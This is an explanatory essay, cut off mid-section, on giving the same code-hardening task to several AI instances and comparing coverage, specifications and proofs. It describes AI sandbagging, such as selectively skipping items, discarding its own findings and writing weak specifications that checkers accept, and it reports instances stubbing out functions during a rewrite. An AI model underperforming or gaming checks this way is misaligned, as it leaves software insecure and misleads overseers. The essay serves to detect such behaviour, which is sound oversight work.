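# Giving the same hardening work to several AI instances and comparing the results

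## What redundant assignment is and how it is run

Redundant assignment means giving the same work to several AI instances and comparing their results. An instance is one separate run of an AI model, with its own context (the text the model can see) and its own workspace (the files it can change). Here the work is hardening, which means changing existing software to make it harder to attack.

The idea is much older than AI. In 1834, Dionysius Lardner recommended having people do the same calculation separately, preferably by different methods, as the surest check on errors. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, credits him with first suggesting what became N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification and a voting program combines the outputs.

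Hardening suits AI because there is so much of it to do. Much old software is written in C, a language that does not stop a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't. *TRACTOR*, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, aims to automate the translation of old C code into the safer language Rust, on the ground that tools for finding bugs are not enough. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry want AI to help secure 100 million lines of code before 2030, which is more than people are likely to read line by line. They cite estimates that memory errors cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in that code.

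### Three kinds of hardening in one small parser

A parser is the part of a program that reads a file and works out what is in it. For example, an image parser written in C might read a file in chunks, each beginning with a number that gives its length. The parser copies that many bytes into a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory, without checking whether they fit. An attacker can write a false length into the file, making the copy run past the end of the buffer and overwrite the memory next to it.

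A memory-safe rewrite moves the parser into a language that prevents such errors. In ordinary Rust, the program checks the position before it writes and halts if the position lies outside the buffer. Rust also has "unsafe" blocks, in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks, so a rewrite can still contain the old errors there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how instances of Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. (Sumner works at Anthropic.) The translation left about 13,000 uses of the unsafe keyword, covering about 4% of the Rust code. Most of those blocks are a single line, often a call into a C library, so they may well be necessary, but someone still has to decide whether each one is.

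The same parser could stay in C and get a specification with a proof. The specification might state that for every possible input file, the parser never writes outside its buffer. The proof is a chain of steps that a program can check without trusting whoever wrote it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) introduces ForCLift, a project that tries to combine this kind of work with the rewrite. It uses formal methods and language models to turn C into Rust code that people can then verify.

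Migration is a smaller change. The code stays in the same language, and the instance replaces a dangerous interface wherever the code uses it, for example by swapping a copy function that ignores the buffer's size for one that takes the size as an argument. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a real case similar to the invented parser. Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender added annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, that make the compiler insert the missing bounds checks. An attacker had earlier used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones, and Popa and Flynn write that the annotations would have made that flaw unexploitable. Human researchers review all of CodeMender's patches, but a patch shows only the places an agent changed, so a reviewer has to look elsewhere for the ones it left unchanged.

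### Why one result settles so little

An item is the smallest unit of work that someone can check off, such as one vulnerability, one call to a dangerous function, one unsafe block or one property to prove. If a parser has 50 dangerous memory accesses, each is an item. A single instance might return a version that compiles and passes the tests but makes only 40 of them safe, leaving the other ten dangerous.

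An instance may leave items undone because it failed to find or solve them, or because it skipped work it could have handled. The delivered file is identical in both cases. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes the second case, in which work looks adequate but is deliberately below par, and includes complex software among the things whose quality people may soon find nearly impossible to verify.

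An instance can skip work without bad intent. During the Bun rewrite, Sumner told Claude to get all the code to compile, and instances began replacing functions that would not compile with stubs (empty stand-ins). Sumner thought they had misread the instruction. The stubs stopped within a few hours after one change to the prompt, which suggests that the instances had been able to do the real work. A placeholder number also remained in the merged code. It reduced the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached that limit.

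Sandbagging is when a model underperforms on purpose. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish two settings. In the first, a model may hide a dangerous capability on a test so that its developer does not restrict its release. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) covers this setting, using models that researchers trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. In the second, a model may hold back on work whose outcome itself determines safety, such as a security review. Hardening belongs to the second setting, and the form of sandbagging to worry about is selective skipping.

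The difference matters for detection. Safety-critical work usually has no answer key, unlike most capability tests. As Finke and colleagues point out, an overseer has to check it, perhaps a human reviewer or a weaker model that people trust more. If the overseer cannot find the ten accesses either, there is nothing to compare the result with. Redundant assignment tries to provide that comparison by giving the same work to other instances.

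### One assignment, from start to finish

In redundant assignment, each of the four instances, A, B, C and D, gets the whole parser. Instances running at the same time usually divide the work instead. Sumner had about 64 Claude instances working at the peak, and they divided the files among themselves. One instance implemented each file and two others reviewed it.

The organiser begins by fixing the unit of work and the specification. For Bun, the unit was a single file, and Sumner tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting the rest. The specification for the parser might require it to produce the same output as the old code on every valid file, reject every malformed file cleanly, and never access memory outside the buffers. Avizienis would have the specification state everything the program must do but not how to do it, because hints about method make the versions more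 likely to share a design, and gaps or ambiguities can cause the same mistake in several versions. Sumner did nearly the opposite and wrote a porting guide that mapped Zig patterns to Rust patterns. This suits a faithful translation and makes versions easier to compare line by line, but an error in the guide can end up in all of them.

The next step is to list the items to be hardened, as completely as possible. Suppose a text search finds 35 of the 50 dangerous accesses, and the other 15 are still unknown because they depend on a length computed by an earlier function. For the 35, someone can find omissions by checking an instance's work against the list, without comparing instances. Comparison then helps show whether the omitted work was feasible. If B, C and D all secured an access that A left open, the task was probably not too hard. The other 15 can be listed only from what the instances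 find.

Then the organiser chooses the models. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training lineage. Hanmer (2009), in *N-Version Programming*, notes that identical copies of a program make identical errors. Two runs of one AI model can differ because its output is partly random, but they share everything the model learned in training. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found programs from one model more alike than programs from different ones. An organiser can vary more than the model. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave one specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. For the parser, A and B are runs of one model, and C and D are runs of a model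 from another family.

Each instance needs its own workspace, with a private copy of the code, no shared notes and no view of what the others have saved. In the full Bun run, instances in a shared workspace were undoing each other's changes within about two minutes. Avizienis's rules for human teams carry over fairly directly. Under those rules, teams may not talk to each other and must send questions in writing to a coordinating team, which answers either the team that asked or everybody. The coordinating team keeps every message so that if two versions later turn out to share a fault, investigators can check whether it leaked from one team to the other.

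When the instances finish, the organiser collects their artefacts (code, tests, specifications, proofs) and each instance's account of what it did and what it left undone. The logs of commands, test runs and proof attempts should come from the surrounding system, because an instance that skips an item may also leave it out of its account.

Comparison starts by screening out versions that plainly do not work. Ron and colleagues admitted a program only if it passed 200 random tests. Someone then has to match up the items across versions, which is hard because A may have split into three functions what D merged into one. In Avizienis's method, the specification states in advance where to compare the versions and which differences to ignore, such as extra spaces in a text output. For the parser, this could mean running all four versions on the same files and filling in a table with a row for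 each dangerous access and a column for each instance.

The last step is to review the differences. A gap in A's column may be a real omission, or the access may be harmless and the other instances too cautious. One of the "fixes" may also not work. Avizienis also wants the response to every outcome written down beforehand, including what to do if the versions reach no consensus.

### Three ways to use the results

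Suppose C alone notices a flaw among the 15 unlisted accesses. The parser adds two lengths, and if both are huge, the sum exceeds the largest number the variable can hold and wraps around to a small one, so the parser reserves too little memory. C supplies a file that crashes the original code. The other three instances report no problem at that access.

Under the union rule, the organiser keeps every valid result that at least one instance produced, so C's finding is included. The rule needs a check that can confirm each result on its own merits, such as a crashing file, a compiler or a proof checker. Otherwise, the organiser also keeps every instance's false alarms. Someone also has to fit C's fix into whichever version of the code is kept.

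A majority vote accepts the output on which most versions agree, so here it discards the finding by three to one. Voting works only when the outputs are comparable and the majority is right. It makes sense where the danger is a wrong answer and nobody can quickly check it. If three versions refuse a malformed file and one accepts it, siding with the three is reasonable. Avizienis notes that comparing only two versions can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it.

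The disagreement flag sends C's finding to a reviewer because the instances differ on it. Two instances are enough to raise a flag, even if both are wrong. The reviewer needs the time and skill to resolve the disagreement.

The union rule and the flag are much better than the vote at catching omissions, because they fail only when every instance misses the item, while the vote fails when most do.

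### The hope as a formula

Let p be the probability that one instance misses a given item, and k the number of instances. Two misses are independent, in the sense that Nogueira and colleagues use for failures, if the probability of both equals the product of the separate probabilities. Extended to k instances, this gives

P(all k instances miss the item) = p^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 4, that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016. One instance working alone would leave about ten of the parser's 50 accesses open. Four together would leave 0.08 on average, or one access in every twelve or so parsers of this size. The same assumption gives the probability of every other split:

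| Instances that miss the item | Probability | Union rule | Majority vote | Disagreement flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4096 | item in | item in | no flag |
| 1 | 0.4096 | item in | item in | flag |
| 2 | 0.1536 | item in | tie | flag |
| 3 | 0.0256 | item in | item out | flag |
| 4 | 0.0016 | item out | item out | no flag |

Voting helps little here. If an item needs three of the four votes, the vote loses 18% of the items, mostly to ties, against 20% for a single instance. An odd number of instances works better, since three would lose about 10% and five about 6%. The flag loses only 0.16%, but it marks 59% of the items, so a reviewer would have to look at 29 of the 50.

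All of these figures assume that the instances miss items independently. If all four instead miss the same ten accesses, p is still 0.2 for each, but their combined work leaves 20% of the items open, and the last three instances add nothing. Comparing the results flags none of these misses, because the instances agree. For real instances, the share left open is presumably between 0.0016 and 0.2, and the following sections examine how far the independence assumption holds.

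## Comparing which items each instance covered

For the image parser, a few rows of the coverage table, which sets items against instances, might look like this, although a real assignment would usually have only one kind of item:

| Item in the original C code | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: sum of two lengths wraps around | no report | no report | report with crashing file | no report |
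| Call site: copy of a chunk's data | migrated | migrated | migrated | migrated |
| Call site: copy of the image's title | unchanged | migrated | migrated | migrated, wrong size |
| Memory write: next pixel | safe Rust | unsafe, reason given | safe Rust | unsafe, no reason |

The rows refer to the original code because it is the only code the four versions have in common. Call sites (the places where a program calls a given function) are the easiest to list, since ordinary software can find them. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, used a parsing tool to find 30,594 places in Pillow, a Python image library, that matched patterns from past vulnerabilities. Filtering and merging left 8,115 for an AI model to judge. Such a list can be incomplete. That version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. Fourteen were never on the list, and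 the filter removed two more. A table built from the list would have no rows for these 16, so it would not show them as gaps.

Unsafe blocks are harder to compare because they exist only in the rewritten code, and each version has its own. A might wrap a whole function in one block while D uses twenty one-line blocks for the same operations, so counting blocks would make D look worse. It is fairer to trace each block back to the C operations it replaced and to record whether each operation is now safe, unsafe with a reason, or unsafe without one.

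The rows for vulnerabilities come mostly from the instances' own reports, so someone first has to work out which reports describe the same flaw.

### Matching reports and removing false ones

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had 24 combinations of model and agent software search one production codebase for flaws. They call matching reports to flaws the hardest part of scaling up the study. They first split any report that bundled several flaws into single claims. For each claim, they searched the flaws already on file by location and description, and a further pass either assigned the claim to one of those flaws or opened a new entry. Reviewers then checked for flaws that this process had wrongly merged or split. Each run got credit for a flaw only once, however often it reported it.

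Both kinds of matching error distort the table. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between autonomous bug-fixing systems, one program contained five buffer overflows on different lines of a single function. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how some systems grouped crashes by function and so treated the five as one. Wu and colleagues used a similarly coarse rule to compare tools, counting two findings as a match if they named the same file and function. The rule agreed with human judgement in 59 of 63 cases, but it would merge most of the rows for a parser with 50 dangerous accesses in a few functions.

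The instances also need to use the same definition of a flaw. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners checked 61,990 add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. The scanners look at different features and apply different rules, so the low overlap is very weak evidence of how thorough each one was.

The organiser also has to remove false reports, since a false report in B's column creates a false gap in A's. Galea Curmi and Wilde used three filters. The model first re-examined its own reports, then a model from another family reviewed the remaining reports, and finally someone had to demonstrate the flaw by running code. The first filter discards many real findings. In 24 runs that they audited, models rejected 1,232 of their own reports, and later review judged 680 of those to be correct. Many of the 680 duplicated flaws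 the run had kept elsewhere, but 455 real flaws were lost completely, compared with 3,979 that were kept. A sandbagging model could also use the first filter to discard a flaw it had found, so the organiser should keep the rejected reports, as Galea Curmi and Wilde did.

Running the code gives better evidence, but it doesn't settle every report. Across 14 projects, Wu and colleagues had 2,933 findings and tested 2,125 of them. They rejected 1,099, obtained evidence from the running program for 644 and could not settle the other 382. They list the 808 untested findings separately from the rejected ones, and a coverage table should also keep the two separate.

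Agreement between instances does not replace this kind of check. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested five configurations of Claude on ten small JavaScript applications, with each configuration searching every application five times. In one application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, in a function that only printed the query and never sent it to a database. In another, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that the security company Snyk's own scanner had not flagged, and this one is probably real.

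A finding can also be correct but not matter to the project. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, gives the example of Apache POI, a document library whose developers tell users to expect any kind of exception when it processes a file. This ruled out the competition findings that were just exceptions.

Fixes need to be checked as carefully as reports. Zhang, Park and colleagues manually reviewed patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 20 of 53 from the coding agent Claude Code were still wrong, as were 26 of 57 from a simpler agent. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause. If the table records wrong patches as finished, it overstates coverage in cells that nobody would think to recheck.

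### How much honest runs differ

Suppose instance A leaves open an access path that instance B secured. To judge whether this is suspicious, the organiser needs to know how often two runs of the same model differ when neither has a reason to hold back.

Wu and colleagues scanned Pillow ten times with OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini, giving it the same 8,115 places in the same batches each time. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the findings often differed between runs. Of the 243 distinct places reported across the ten runs, 56 appeared in every run and 55 appeared in only one. An average run covered 55.3% of the combined list, three runs covered 75.8% and five covered 85.7%. Almost all the differences arose because the model called a place buggy in one run and harmless in another, not because a run missed it. Nobody tested the findings by running the code, so some of the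 differences may be disagreement about false alarms.

Galea Curmi and Wilde avoid that problem by counting only confirmed flaws. They ran each of their 24 combinations twice and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

J = items found in both runs / items found in at least one run

Identical lists give 1, and lists with nothing in common give 0. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in its first run and 115 in its second. The two lists shared 82, so together they contained 160, and J = 82 / 160 = 0.51. Across the 24 combinations, J ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, with a median of 0.50. At a J of 0.50, a third of the flaws that one run finds are missing from the other. If B secures 30 accesses and A leaves ten of those open, this is about what two honest runs would produce. (A few combinations had different settings in the two runs, which may have added to the variation.)

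A high overlap between runs does not mean that a model is thorough. Gemma-4-31B had the highest index, but it found only 19 flaws in one run and the same 19 plus four more in the next, of the 265 that all the models found together. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The study ran six models three times on four WordPress plugins with five different prompts. Depending on the model, 50% to 95% of the plugin and prompt combinations gave the same result all three times. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the known flaw less than half the time. The models missed one of the four flaws in all 90 attempts.

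The Snyk study seems to point the other way. Of the Claude configurations' 158 findings that matched the reference list, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 extra reports, which were not on the list, only 22 (about 14%) appeared in all five, and 80 appeared in just one. Tal and colleagues conclude that true findings were usually stable and that the extra reports varied much more, though they accept that some of the extra reports are probably real flaws.

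The difference between reference findings and extra reports isn't that clear-cut. The reference list came from Snyk's own product, Snyk Code, so a real flaw that it missed counts as an extra report. The scoring was also stricter for extra reports. A reference finding counted as found again if the run named the right type of flaw, while an extra report had to name the same file and line. An extra report that moved by one line was therefore counted as new, which may explain part of the difference. The applications were also tiny, and flaws in tiny programs are presumably easier to find twice. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's much larger codebase, confirmed flaws varied a lot.

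Honest gaps also become more likely as the number of items grows. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files containing one to nine flaws. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when there was one per file but only 39% when there were nine. That is an older model, and newer ones may do better. But an instance working on a parser with 50 dangerous accesses in one file might still stop early without intending to hide anything.

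All these figures come from looking for flaws. Migration may vary less, because an instance that works through a list of call sites does not have to discover them. The organiser would do best to run the same model several times on the work in question and use the measured variation as a baseline. However, if the model skips the same items in every run, the baseline will make skipping them look normal.

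### Overlap between different systems

Different systems find some of the flaws that others miss. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the best model found 160 of the 265 confirmed flaws across its two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model.

Wu and colleagues compared five setups on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, using 64 flaws that its developers later disclosed. Two setups used Wu and colleagues' own tool with different models and together found 35. The other three found 22, 15 and 3. The union rule, which counts every flaw found by at least one setup, gives 43, eight more than their tool alone. All five setups missed the other 21. If their tool and the other three setups had missed flaws independently, multiplying their miss rates shows that all would have missed about 14, so their misses overlapped more than independence predicts. Part of the reason is that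 four of the 21 were in assembly code and a header file that none of the tools could read.

The AI Cyber Challenge final was a larger comparison, in which seven teams' systems looked for flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. DARPA reports that the systems together found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 63 planted flaws in total, while Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 70, so the systems together found either 86% or 77% of them.

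Many of the individual gaps in that contest came from operational failures rather than an inability to find flaws. One team's scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Compiling the network tool Wireshark for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two other systems. The winning system silently failed on every Apache POI challenge while still signalling that it was running. Zhang, Park and colleagues, several of whom were on competing teams, could not tell from the logs whether a low score reflected a lack of ability or an outage. A coverage table therefore needs a separate entry for items that an instance never reached, and logs good enough to identify them.

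They dealt with this by testing what was feasible. They chose basic techniques of the kinds every team had invested in, added Claude Code for comparison, and ran them on each planted flaw in a laboratory, without the pressures of the competition. Together, Claude Code and the simpler patching agent fixed 36 of the 63 flaws, including nine that no competing system had patched. An organiser could do the same with a gap in A's column by giving that item to another agent under good conditions.

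### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between instances can also help estimate how many flaws are missing from the table. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, credit Dan Geer with applying it to software vulnerabilities. In their example, someone catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. A week later, the person catches 62 frogs, and six have marks. If the same share of all the frogs in the pond have marks, there are about 41 × 62 / 6 = 424 frogs. In software inspection, two reviewers who read the same code separately replace the two catches, and a flaw counts as marked if the first reviewer found it.

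Suppose A finds 30 flaws in the parser, B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. A found 18 of B's 24, or 75%. If A is equally good at finding the flaws that B missed, then A's 30 are 75% of all the flaws, and the total is 40:

N = (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together, A and B found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four should be left.

If there were ten more flaws that both instances always skip, the true total would be 50, but A would still find 30, B would still find 24, and they would still have 18 in common. The estimate would stay at 40. The organiser would believe that the instances had found 36 of 40 flaws, or 90%, when they had found 36 of 50, or 72%.

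For the estimate to be right, both instances must work on the same code, every report must be genuine, and the matching must be correct. One instance finding a flaw must also tell us nothing about whether the other will find it. Some of these assumptions fail in opposite directions:

| What goes wrong | A's finds | B's finds | Shared | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 40 |
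| Both always skip ten further flaws | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 50 |
| Matching overlooks six of the shared finds | 30 | 24 | 12 | 60 | 40 |
| Each instance adds six different false reports | 36 | 30 | 18 | 60 | 40 |

Sloppy matching and false reports usually make the estimate too high, and shared skipping makes it too low. Honest runs of one model also tend to make it too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Let pᵢ be the probability that a run finds flaw i, and suppose the two runs are otherwise independent. Each run then finds Σpᵢ flaws on average, and they share Σpᵢ². The estimate comes to roughly

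(Σpᵢ)² / Σpᵢ²

This is never more than the true number, and equals it only if every flaw is equally easy to find. If 25 of 50 flaws each have a 90% chance of being found and the other 25 each have a 10% chance, each run finds 25 on average, the two runs share about 20, and the estimate is about 30. A flaw that both runs always skip is the extreme case, with pᵢ = 0.

Galea Curmi and Wilde's figures make it possible to check this on real code. They do not calculate these estimates themselves, but the last column follows from their counts:

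| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Shared | Found in either run | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 160 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 130 | 137 |
| Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 105 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 23 |

The codebase had at least 265 flaws. The same calculation gives too low a number for all 24 models, and the highest estimate is 178, for GLM-5.3. Someone who ran only Gemma twice would conclude that nothing was left to find when more than 240 flaws remained. So even without deliberate skipping, an estimate of the remaining flaws based on two runs of one model can be far too low.

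More runs of the same model help only a little with this. Wu and colleagues used Chao2, a version of the method for many runs, which relies on the number of findings that turn up in only one or two runs. From ten runs on Pillow, they estimated that the model would eventually report about 302 places, compared with the 243 it had reported. They note that this is not an estimate of the vulnerabilities in Pillow, because it leaves out anything the model never got to judge, including the 16 vulnerabilities that never reached it.

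Pairing A with a model from another family can give a much better estimate. Suppose that model, C, finds 30 of the 50 flaws, spread evenly, so that 24 are among the 40 that A looks for and six are among the ten that A skips. A found 75% of those 40, so A and C should share 18. The estimate is then 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, which is correct even though A skips a fifth of the flaws, because only one of the two has to sample evenly. The method fails if C shares A's blind spot, which may happen when the two families learned from similar data.

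Another version works for instances that search one after the other, where the second gets the code after the first has fixed the flaws it found. If the first finds n₁ flaws and the second, making the same effort, finds n₂, the estimated original number of flaws is n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). In Aggarwal and Singh's example, the first search finds 80 flaws and the second finds 60, which gives 80² / 20 = 320. If the second searcher holds back and finds only 20, the estimate drops to 107. With this version, low effort by the second searcher makes the code look cleaner than it is, so it is a poor choice when the organiser doubts the instances' effort.

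### Testing whether one instance's gaps cluster

A model that skips selectively would presumably leave more gaps in one class of item than in others. In the example with ten skipped flaws, suppose C and D together find all 50. The table then has 50 rows, and A has gaps in 20 of them. If the ten skipped flaws are all the flaws of one kind, such as those involving lengths that the parser calculates by subtraction, then A missed the entire class.

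If A's 20 gaps had fallen at random, about four of them would be in that class, and the probability of A missing all ten items in it would be about 1 in 56,000. But honest gaps don't fall at random, so this doesn't prove that A left the items out deliberately. Nobody suspects Claude Opus 4.6 of hiding flaws in the Snyk study, yet both of its configurations missed every cross-site request forgery flaw (one that lets a malicious website act in a user's name) in all five runs, while finding every SQL injection on the reference list. The other three configurations found the request forgery flaws every time.

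Items that an instance handles together tend to go wrong together. In the Pillow runs, the model changed its verdict on 509 places, which were in only 153 of the 1,345 batches. When it changed one verdict in a batch, it often changed the others too, so ten gaps in one batch may come from a single decision.

A fairer test compares A with other runs of the same model on the same code, divided into the same batches. The organiser sorts the items into classes before looking at any results and leaves out items that no instance handled correctly. For each class, the organiser calculates how much larger A's share of gaps is than the average across all the runs, and takes the largest excess as A's score. Scoring every other run the same way prevents the organiser from picking out whichever class makes A look bad. If A is another honest run, it has a 1 in 20 chance of the highest score among 20 runs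 (ignoring ties), so a 5% test needs 19 comparison runs, which can be expensive on a large codebase.

This test can show that A behaved differently from other runs of its model, but it can't detect skipping that all the runs share. B left the same ten flaws open, and if the 19 comparison runs did too, A's score would be ordinary. The organiser could then give a fresh instance only one of the ten accesses to fix, or plant items of the same kind in the next assignment. If the instance fixes the access at once, the model can do the work, but it may still have missed the flaw by accident when it was one of 50 in the same file.

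## Comparing the strength of specifications and tests

A coverage table can list both A and B as having proved their parsers correct even if one specification is much weaker than the other. A proof checker confirms only that code meets its specification, not that the specification rules out enough wrong behaviour.

If the specification for a list-sorting routine only requires the output to be in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets it, and the checker accepts the proof. If the specification also requires the output to be a permutation of the input (the same elements in some order), that routine fails on every non-empty input.

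The parser has a similar problem. One of its functions reads a given number of bytes from a given position in the buffer. Suppose A proves that the function returns either exactly those bytes or an error. This specification rules out reading past the end of the buffer, but a function that always returns an error also satisfies it, and a parser built on that function can't open any image.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a weak specification written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The function should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification only requires that the answer is not negative, so the checker also accepts a version that always returns 0. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the right answer is 462. The benchmark that contained this specification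 had labelled it strong. The paper also describes IronFleet, a distributed system whose builders had proved it correct. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so when Fonseca and colleagues switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, the proof still succeeded.

An instance can skip work by writing a weak specification, which is easier to prove and which the checker accepts like any other.

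### Ranking two specifications

The specification of a function usually has a precondition, which the caller must satisfy before calling it, and a postcondition, which the function guarantees when it returns. Call these P₁ and Q₁ for specification 1, and P₂ and Q₂ for specification 2. Specification 1 is at least as strong as specification 2 if

P₂ ⇒ P₁

(P₂ and Q₁) ⇒ Q₂

The arrow means "implies". The first line means that any function call allowed under specification 2 is also allowed under specification 1, so specification 1 requires no more of the caller. The second line means that specification 1 guarantees at least as much as specification 2 wherever specification 2 applies.

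Suppose three instances specify the parser's read function like this:

| Instance | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | returns the requested bytes or an error |
| B | the requested bytes lie inside the buffer | returns the requested bytes |
| C | none | returns the requested bytes if they lie inside the buffer, and an error if they don't |

C's specification is stronger than A's because it forbids errors on valid requests. It is stronger than B's because it makes the same guarantee for valid requests and also covers invalid ones.

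A's and B's specifications can't be ranked. B guarantees more for valid requests but nothing at all for invalid ones, which are the ones an attacker would send. A covers invalid requests but lets the function refuse valid ones. The organiser can combine the two:

Precondition: P₁ or P₂

Postcondition: (if P₁ held, then Q₁) and (if P₂ held, then Q₂)

This is the union rule applied to specifications. Here the result is exactly C's specification. B's part requires the bytes for every valid request, and A's part leaves an error as the only allowed result for an invalid one, since the requested bytes don't exist. Sometimes the combined specification contradicts itself, for example if one instance requires the parser to accept empty chunks and another requires it to reject them. No code can satisfy both, so a person has to look up what the file format allows.

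Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, automated this kind of ranking for Verus, a proof checker for Rust. They used Verus to try to prove the implications in both directions between each AI-written specification and a reference. Of 7,081 specifications whose code Verus had accepted, 3,765 failed at least one implication. Among those, Verus proved 1,599 at least as strong as the reference and 599 at most as strong, and proved neither for the other 1,567. Some of these probably can't be ranked, but for others Verus may have failed to find a proof. Wang and colleagues also compared postconditions on all inputs, including ones that no caller may use, so some specifications look different when the difference doesn't matter. Including P₂ in the second line above avoids this, but they left it out because it makes it harder to see which clause caused a failure.

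A stronger specification isn't always better. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 if the number is missing. A specification that always requires a position in the list guarantees more, but no program can meet it when the number is missing.

The reference specification can also be weaker than the specifications compared with it. In Wang and colleagues' study, the reference for finding the smallest element of a list did not require the answer to be in the list, but all 11 accepted specifications, which came from five models, did. After Wang and colleagues added the requirement, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to the corrected reference.

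### Checking every instance's code against every specification

A cross-check tests each instance's code against each instance's specification. Suppose A's code wrongly refuses a chunk that ends exactly at the end of the buffer, B's code copies the bytes without checking anything, and C's code is right:

| | A's specification | B's specification | C's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's code | proved | fails: refuses a valid chunk | fails: refuses a valid chunk |
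| B's code | fails: reads past the buffer | proved | fails: reads past the buffer |
| C's code | proved | proved | proved |

Each diagonal cell checks an instance's code against its own specification, and all of them pass. The other cells show that only C's code meets all three specifications and only C's specification rejects both faulty versions.

A's column accepts both A's code and C's code, although they behave differently on a valid chunk. Silva and colleagues call a specification weak when two programs meet it but give different outputs for the same permitted input. This definition only works for deterministic programs. Their tool has to create the second program, but in redundant assignment the other instances supply it. Some differences don't matter, such as different wording in an error message.

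B's specification passes this test because it allows only one output for each input that its precondition permits, but it leaves the bounds check to the caller. The proof checker requires a proof of the precondition if the calling code also goes through it, but nobody checks the precondition if that code is ordinary C or Rust. The organiser therefore has to compare preconditions separately and find out who is responsible for each one.

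A failed cell can mean that the code is wrong, that the specification is wrong or that nobody found a proof. C's code comes with a proof that it meets C's specification, but someone has to write new proofs that it meets A's and B's. AI models often fail at this sort of work. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), they produced verified code for 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. The organiser should mark an unproved cell as failed only if an input demonstrates the failure, and as undecided otherwise.

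Running a specification can settle some of the undecided cells. Specifications are logical statements, which a computer can't normally run, but Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus so that it can turn many of them into ordinary Rust code. Their system first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a particular case. If the proof fails, it runs the specification on that case. An organiser could collect test cases from all the instances and check every specification against them.

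The grid should include tests too. Suppose C wrote a test that reads four bytes from the start of an eight-byte buffer and checks that the read returns those four bytes. The organiser can run it on A's and B's code, and can also use it to check their specifications. When Dafny verifies a test, it uses only the specifications of the functions the test calls, so it can prove that C's test succeeds under B's specification but not under A's, which also allows an error. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that tests of this kind consistently exposed weak postconditions in 110 Dafny programs, even where the function had passed the proof checker. In a few cases the tests also had to include statements that should fail, to catch preconditions that were too weak or postconditions that were too strong.

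The choice of test cases matters a lot. Wang and colleagues changed specifications in known ways to make 943 variants, and their test cases detected 81.8% of them. In one variant, they deleted the requirement that a number be greater than zero. The tests missed it because every invalid input in the set also broke another rule. So each malformed test file for the parser should break only one rule.

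Some evidence suggests that disagreements between specifications are worth a reviewer's time. *FCP* (2026) had two AI agents write specifications for hardware designs, and all 45 disagreements between the specifications turned out to be real errors. This result covers only four designs and leaves out any errors that both agents made.

### Mutation testing

If all three versions of the code were right, every cell in the grid would be "proved", and A's weak specification would go unnoticed. Mutation testing solves this with a tool that inserts one small fault into the code and runs the proof checker again. If the checker still accepts the code, the specification may be too weak to exclude that fault.

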